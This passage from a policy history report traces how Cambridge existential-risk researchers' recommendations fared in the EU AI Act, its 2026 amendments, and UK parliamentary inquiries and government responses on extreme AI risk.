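| Developers should not decide whether their own systems are high-risk | 2020 | 6 | Partly adopted: the law lists high-risk uses, but developers can exempt a listed system if they document why it poses no significant risk |
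| Several tiers of risk | 2020 | 5, 6, 50 | Adopted: four tiers, from prohibited to minimal risk |
| Records of compute | 2020 | 11, 53 | Adopted: part of the technical documentation for high-risk systems and general-purpose models |
| Records and sharing of incidents | 2020, 2021 | 73 | Partly adopted: developers report serious incidents to the authorities, but there is no anonymous database for sharing lesser ones |
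| Duties on suppliers of general-purpose AI | 2020, 2021 | 25, 51, 53 | Partly adopted: suppliers have duties, but lighter ones than the high-risk requirements |
| No exemption for systems already in use | 2020 | 111 | Rejected: most are exempt until their design changes significantly |
| Power to add new high-risk areas | 2021 | 7 | Rejected: point 1(a) remains |
| Societal harm as a reason to list a system | 2021 | 7 | Rejected: the test is still health, safety and fundamental rights |
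| Scheduled reviews | 2021 | 112 | Adopted: yearly for the listed uses, every four years for the areas |

The researchers did not get most of their main request. The European Commission's Article 43 requires "internal control", in which developers check their own systems, for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. The Commission had already made this change in its 2021 draft, but Clarke and colleagues neither objected to it in their feedback nor explained why they had dropped the point.

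On fine-tuning, the Act divides the duties between the software firm and the model's builder. The software firm must meet the high-risk requirements if its product has a high-risk use. The builder must provide technical documentation for the authorities and information for firms that build on the model, which EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists as Annexes XI and XII. Models with "systemic risk" under Article 51 face further duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. So compute, which Belfield and colleagues had wanted mainly as evidence for auditors, also helps to decide which rules apply. The definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole, so the Act keeps a version of the societal-harm test for the most powerful models.

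For other systems, the test in *Article 7* of the adopted text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is lopsided. The Commission must weigh a system's benefits to "society at large", but the only harms it counts are those to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The first yearly review of Annex III gave some support to the 2021 feedback. In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials considered chatbots that offer mental health support, which resemble the digital assistants that Clarke and colleagues had described. Some count as medical devices, which face separate rules. Officials conceded that most of the others fit none of the listed high-risk uses, but decided to monitor them and proposed no change to the annex. They left the question of whether to add new areas to a review due by August 2028.

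The same review shows the problem with having no European incident database. Officials relied mainly on a collection that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development compiles from public sources, mostly news coverage. It held 3,791 incidents over 17 months, but the summaries were often too brief for officials to tell which part of the Act applied.

The researchers had selected a pause on biometric identification on the form. The EU went further, but did not impose a general ban. Article 5 prohibits the police from identifying people remotely in public spaces in real time, with exceptions such as searches for missing persons and suspects in serious crimes. Identification from recorded footage remains legal under the high-risk rules.

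The Act, its 2026 amendments and the Commission's first review do not mention CSER, LCFI or the researchers' submissions, so the adopted requests are at best uncredited matches. JD Supra, a legal news service, counted 304 pieces of feedback on the 2021 draft, and the Oxford response shows how much such documents could overlap. The draft already included a yearly review of Annex III when Clarke and colleagues asked for scheduled reviews. Lawmakers agreed the rules on general-purpose models in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject.

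The recommendation on compute is the one most likely to have influenced the Commission. The 2020 response asked for records of compute "used to build, test and validate" AI systems, and the Commission's 2021 draft required nearly the same thing in similar words. But the White Paper had already used that phrase about training methods, so the similar wording is weak evidence of influence. The researchers also had other ways to reach officials. Clarke and colleagues mentioned many useful discussions with the Commission and a presentation at its 2020 AI Alliance Assembly.

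### Amendments and delays in 2026

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. A week before the deadline, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them. They will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Parliament had approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

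Lawmakers said that compliance had been more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This supports Chivot's side on cost, although the lawmakers blamed late preparation, not the requirements themselves. The researchers warned about general-purpose models in 2021, and the duties on those models have applied since August 2025. The rules on high-risk systems, the researchers' main subject in 2020, are not in operation as of December 2026.

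The European Parliament and Council also changed several of the provisions in the table. If other firms turn a supplier's system into a high-risk product, the supplier must now share technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, or face fines. This is closer to what Belfield and colleagues wanted, but a supplier can avoid these duties by clearly ruling out high-risk uses. The amendments also confirm that a manufacturer does not need an independent assessment merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

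The exemption for existing systems now lasts longer because it depends on the postponed dates. It also covers later copies of the same model. A company that sells one unit of a recruitment system to a private employer in November 2027 can keep selling identical units for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

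Another amendment bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, including systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. In its yearly review in May 2026, the Commission had identified the lack of such a ban, which took effect on 2 December. Lawmakers did not change Article 7, so the Commission still cannot add a high-risk area without new legislation.

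## Evidence on extreme risk to the UK government and Parliament since 2021

The House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning in October 2020, during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. CSER could expect a friendlier hearing than in 2017 because its co-founder Martin Rees sat on the committee, as did Lord Browne of Ladyton, who declared that he was a visiting researcher at the centre.

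Simon Beard answered the committee's questions in an online session on 13 January 2021. Five colleagues sent written evidence on behalf of the centre. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, defines extreme risks, explains how CSER analyses them and recommends ways for the government to prepare. It discusses AI alongside pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

### How CSER defines and classifies extreme risks

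The centre used "extreme risks" as a collective term for global catastrophic and existential risks. A global catastrophic risk could cause great loss of life or value across the world. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold, and Avin and colleagues cited two: 10% of the human population (nearly 800 million people in 2021) and 10 million deaths. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, or roughly 3% of humanity, so it meets only the lower threshold. The submission did not recommend either one, so a government deciding which disasters to plan for would have to choose.

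An existential catastrophe would leave no chance of meaningful recovery, so none has ever happened. Officials therefore can't estimate the likelihood of one from past cases, as they partly can for floods or terrorist attacks. The researchers asked the committee to make sure that the government's risk assessment could also handle unprecedented dangers.

CSER recommended analysing any extreme risk in three parts: the critical system that a threat disrupts, the mechanism that spreads the harm worldwide, and the failure to prevent or limit it. A critical system is one that helps humanity survive in its current form. CSER sorts these systems into seven levels, from the physical features of a habitable planet up to institutions and technologies.

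The main example was a disease outbreak. The critical system is human anatomy, because the disease attacks a crucial part of the body and kills a large share of the people it infects. Transport networks and human contact spread it around the world, and the authorities fail to identify and contain it quickly enough. Interrupting any of these steps could stop the outbreak from becoming a global catastrophe, so a government can act before it knows what the next pathogen will be.

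The scheme can be applied to AI, although Avin and colleagues did not work through an AI example. Suppose an AI system that manages electricity grids has a flaw that causes blackouts. The grid is the critical system, the harm spreads because many countries bought the same software, and prevention fails because the developer skipped tests to beat a competitor to market. The scheme shows where to intervene, but it does not produce probabilities, so a minister could not use it to decide whether to spend the next million pounds on AI or on vaccines.

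### The argument against studying hazards one at a time

Avin and colleagues called it "dangerously simplistic" to list hazards such as asteroids, climate change and new technologies and look for a remedy for each, because the danger from a hazard depends on the society it strikes. An earthquake, for example, is a risk only if people have built infrastructure that it can destabilise. Direct technological fixes also do surprisingly little if the underlying weakness remains. One such weakness was that democracies struggle to reach informed collective decisions during a crisis, a problem that political polarisation and new technology were making worse.

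Applying this argument to AI, the researchers wanted officials to examine developers' circumstances as well as their software, and to ask whether competition or conflicting incentives made someone more likely to deploy an unsafe system. They recommended investing in regulation, auditing and academic research so that outsiders could hold developers to account. For military technology, they wanted risk assessment to begin at the earliest stages of development and procurement, and accountability to last for a system's whole lifetime.

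They also thought Britain could take an early lead on international prohibitions and arms control for military AI, especially AI connected to nuclear forces. A false alarm could be fatal in a system that advises commanders on whether to launch. They cited Britain's leading role in the Biological Weapons Convention as grounds for optimism. That precedent is less encouraging than it seems, because the convention has no inspectorate and software is easier to hide than a weapons laboratory.

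Stephen Cave of LCFI, who appeared beside Beard, argued against focusing on single hazards in evidence to the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee (2021). He said a committee considering the steam engine 200 years ago might have made rules to stop engines exploding but missed the industrialisation of warfare and the rapid growth of cities. He suggested starting from outcomes the country wants to avoid, such as civil unrest or the collapse of infrastructure, and asking how AI and other technologies could contribute to each.

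Sharing a risk among all departments can easily leave none of them responsible for it, a drawback that Cave partly acknowledged. The existing system assigned each risk to a government department, which made someone responsible but encouraged departments to work in isolation. He thought the Cabinet Office already had the structure to coordinate them.

Beard criticised the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document behind the public National Risk Register, for looking only at the immediate future and treating risks as external events. The assessment gave a lot of attention to attacks, a reasonable amount to accidents and very little to systemic risks. Because it was secret, it did not go through the peer review that Beard would expect for academic work.

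Beard gave the pandemic as an example, telling the committee that the national biosecurity strategy had favoured general preparations, such as stockpiling protective equipment and investing in laboratories, but that policy followed the security assessment, which had singled out influenza. Beard also said that the Ministry of Defence assessed the risks of new technology only under current conditions, although the ministry might use it alongside very different technology 10, 20 or 30 years later.

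Beard said that some trained forecasters can predict events about 12 months ahead, but that there was no real evidence that any individual did better than others beyond that. Beard therefore saw horizon scanning, a structured search for emerging risks, as a way to pool what a diverse group already knew. Beard wanted the government to publish how it ran such exercises and used the results, so that people it had left out could say so.

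### The advice to the Cabinet Office

In July 2021, the government issued a call for evidence for its planned National Resilience Strategy. Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) replied for CSER on 27 September with *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*. They welcomed the government's recognition of existential risk as a separate category, but objected to its suggestion that planning for such risks might "not be practicable" because they were statistically unlikely.

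They answered first that unlikely disasters can still justify preparation. The chance of a large asteroid strike over the next century is perhaps one in a million, yet the American and European space agencies plan for it. They also answered that small annual risks accumulate, citing models in which the yearly chance of nuclear war may be as high as 1.17%. At that rate, a child born in 2021 would have a nearly 60% chance of seeing a nuclear war in their lifetime.

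The arithmetic is right for a lifetime of about 78 years, but it relies on a high estimate and an assumption that the risk never changes. Many nuclear wars would also fall well short of ending humanity. The example still shows that a yearly figure can make a danger look small, which was enough to answer the government's passage. Maas and colleagues gave no comparable estimate for AI, which has no historical record to base one on.

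On AI, the researchers mainly wanted the government to measure the technology for itself. Officials relied on convening experts, which the researchers considered too slow and piecemeal. They proposed that the government track research progress, analyse deployed systems for harm and develop better measures of AI's effects on society. They said contractors could do some of the work, but the government should set the objectives and keep the core data.

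They also predicted that, without such monitoring, companies would increasingly know things that officials did not, and unexpected products would provoke "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". The private sector would then fund its own measurement schemes to suit its commercial interests.

Other recommendations concerned critical national infrastructure, such as power and water. Maas and colleagues wanted operators' AI suppliers to be able to prove their safety claims through the audits, red-teaming and incident sharing that CSER researchers had recommended to the European Commission. They warned that automatic fail-safes can make an accident worse by encouraging staff to trust the machine too much. They supported legally binding standards for operators and tests of whether attackers could fool an AI system with misleading inputs.

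On defence, CSER's submissions recommended that the government keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, persuade other nuclear states to do the same, and create a new authority for the safety of defence software. These proposals came from *Future Proof*, a 2021 report by Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, which also proposed spending £35 million a year on computing for AI safety and socially beneficial research. If ministers had adopted any of these proposals, CSER would have been at most one of several sources.

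Under the call for evidence, organisations such as CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were expected to monitor existential risks and report changes in their likelihood. Maas and colleagues reasonably asked what kind of reports the government wanted and what it would do with them. Relying on university centres for a national warning system was fragile in any case, and Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024.

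### The committee's report and the risk register

The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* on 3 December 2021. According to PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*, the committee wanted the government to stop trying to forecast and mitigate discrete risks and to build a more holistic system of preparedness. In UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, the committee also criticised the existing strategy as "centralised and opaque".

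Both conclusions are close to what Avin, Beard and their colleagues had argued. But the committee received 99 pieces of written evidence and heard 85 witnesses, according to CSIC, a Cambridge engineering centre. After Covid-19, many people besides them had reason to complain about a system that had prepared for influenza. CSER's clearest link to the report was Rees. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the minister who replied to the House of Lords debate on the report, said Rees had "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" it.

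The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with the "spirit" of the report. Ten months later, in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), members were still asking when the government would publish the revised risk register, appoint a head of resilience and open a planned training academy. Rees told the House of Lords that the country was "still in denial" about new mega-threats.

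The government published the revised register in August 2023. It listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a lasting challenge that can make emergencies more likely, and did not assess it separately, as it did floods and cyberattacks. This was closer to Cave's view of AI as a general influence on many dangers, but the lack of a scenario or likelihood also makes the risk harder to plan for.

### Submissions from 2022 onwards

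Jess Whittlestone, who helped write both 2021 submissions, had left Cambridge by 2022. CSaP's *Dr Jess Whittlestone* lists her as head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks, and as a former deputy director of an AI programme run jointly by CSER and LCFI. Her move makes it harder to tell which later proposals are CSER's.

Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022) submitted *Future of compute review* to the government's review of the country's computing needs. They represented the think tank and CSER, along with another Cambridge laboratory and the AI company Anthropic. They asked for more computing power for academics, who had far less than companies and so struggled to check companies' work.

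*Future of compute review* also recommended that the government monitor how developers used compute. It argued that compute is easier to oversee than data, algorithms or talent because officials can count it and relatively few firms supply it. Oversight would be tiered, with closer attention to the projects that used the most compute. Two of the five authors worked for Anthropic, which suggests that at least one large developer could accept such monitoring, but also that a company helped to design rules it would have to follow.

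The Centre for Long-Term Resilience considered the review's final report a missed opportunity on governing compute. The Centre proposed that researchers who wanted large amounts of publicly funded compute should first have to show that they would use it responsibly or accept outside scrutiny. The Lords had recommended a similar condition on research funding in 2018, but the Centre's proposal applied to a resource the government could withhold.

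The House of Commons committee on science and technology opened an inquiry into AI governance in October 2022. UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* gives the deadline for evidence as 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The committee published two submissions with a connection to CSER's authors:

- GAI0094, by Haydn Belfield, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin, with José Hernández-Orallo of Valencia and Giulio Corsi of LCFI;
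- GAI0071, by Whittlestone and Richard Moulange, a doctoral student at Cambridge's MRC Biostatistics Unit.

Only the first submission counts as CSER evidence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, presented the second as its own work in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*. Whittlestone and Moulange recommended international cooperation, expert bodies to find gaps in regulation, and possibly cross-sector rules that anticipate extreme risks. None of the inquiry's 33 oral witnesses came from CSER.

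The government's White Paper on AI regulation followed in March 2023. It relied on existing regulators to apply five principles in their sectors, with a central function to monitor risks across the economy. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the White Paper cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and a paper by Whittlestone and Jack Clark on why governments should monitor AI. Maas and colleagues had drawn most of their monitoring proposals from the second paper.

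The government cited a CSER researcher's work on monitoring and then set up a monitoring function, which is the strongest sign of CSER's influence in the British record after 2021. However, the government credited the research, not the submission to the Cabinet Office. CSER also did not specify in its notice which passages the citations support, so the notice does not prove that the government adopted CSER's ideas and credited them.

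CSER and LCFI researchers published comments on the White Paper. Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the plan for the central function to consider "high impact but low probability" dangers, including existential risks from artificial general intelligence. Harry Law, a student fellow at LCFI, warned that regulators would need money and technical skill to do what the government expected of them. In its February 2024 reply to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government said it was recruiting a team to assess and monitor risks across sectors.

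### Parliament's changing view of extreme AI risk

In 2018 the Lords largely set aside catastrophe from future AI. *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, included the "existential challenge" last on a list of twelve, after subjects such as copyright, liability and employment. As the first international AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park that November, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, called it "just one of the 12" in the committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023).

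The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, in May 2024. The committee thought the government was probably right to judge existential risk high in impact but low in probability. It wanted regulators to concentrate on "here-and-now impacts" and left existential risk mainly to the national security apparatus, supported by the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up to test advanced models.

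Three years earlier, Beard had criticised the same apparatus for its secrecy and short time horizon. The committee's division of labour assigns the problem to people with access to intelligence and some power to act on it. It also moves the problem away from the outside scrutiny that CSER had asked for, and from the regulators who deal with AI companies every day.

Some of the committee's other findings supported CSER's researchers. Members called the £10 million the government had announced for regulators "clearly insufficient", a worry Law shared. Ministers had promised regulators a fund of the same size in 2018. The committee was also concerned by reports that the AI Safety Institute had struggled to get access to companies' models before release. Maas and colleagues had predicted that companies would know much more than officials, and a public institute does not solve that problem if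 developers can decide what it can examine.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was more sceptical, judging in a February 2024 report on large language models that existential risks would almost certainly not materialise within three years, and probably not within ten. In the House of Lords debate *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, one peer complained that the report had devoted only seven of its 259 paragraphs to existential risks. The peer quoted Rees, who had compared precautions against catastrophe to fire insurance, which people buy although they do not expect their house to burn down.

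The insurance comparison is fair up to a point, since a low probability is no reason to ignore a disaster that would kill everyone. But insurers can price fire risk because many houses have burned, and no similar record exists for AI catastrophes. The argument therefore supports spending something but doesn't show how much. The committee's ten-year estimate had the same weakness, because it was also made without such a record.

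Ministers have since become more willing to discuss the most extreme possibilities. Narayan, a minister in the science department, told Parliament in a written answer on 3 December that the possibility of artificial superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Two weeks later, Narayan wrote in another answer that the possible loss of control over advanced systems "warrants close attention". Both answers referred to the work of the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute.

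The subject has also spread beyond the technology committees. On 17 December 2025 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it had the hard job of separating "mundane issues" such as privacy, bias and unemployment from existential risks. The Lords had also described some risks as mundane in their 2018 report, but argued that these were the real ones. In January 2026 peers debated a moratorium on superintelligent AI, which would have had no obvious place in that report.

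The Commons committee said in 2024 that the next government should be ready to introduce AI-specific laws if voluntary commitments and existing regulators proved insufficient. Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. When the Lords debated superintelligence 18 months later, Parliament had not passed such a law, and the AI Security Institute still had no statutory power to make companies submit models for testing.
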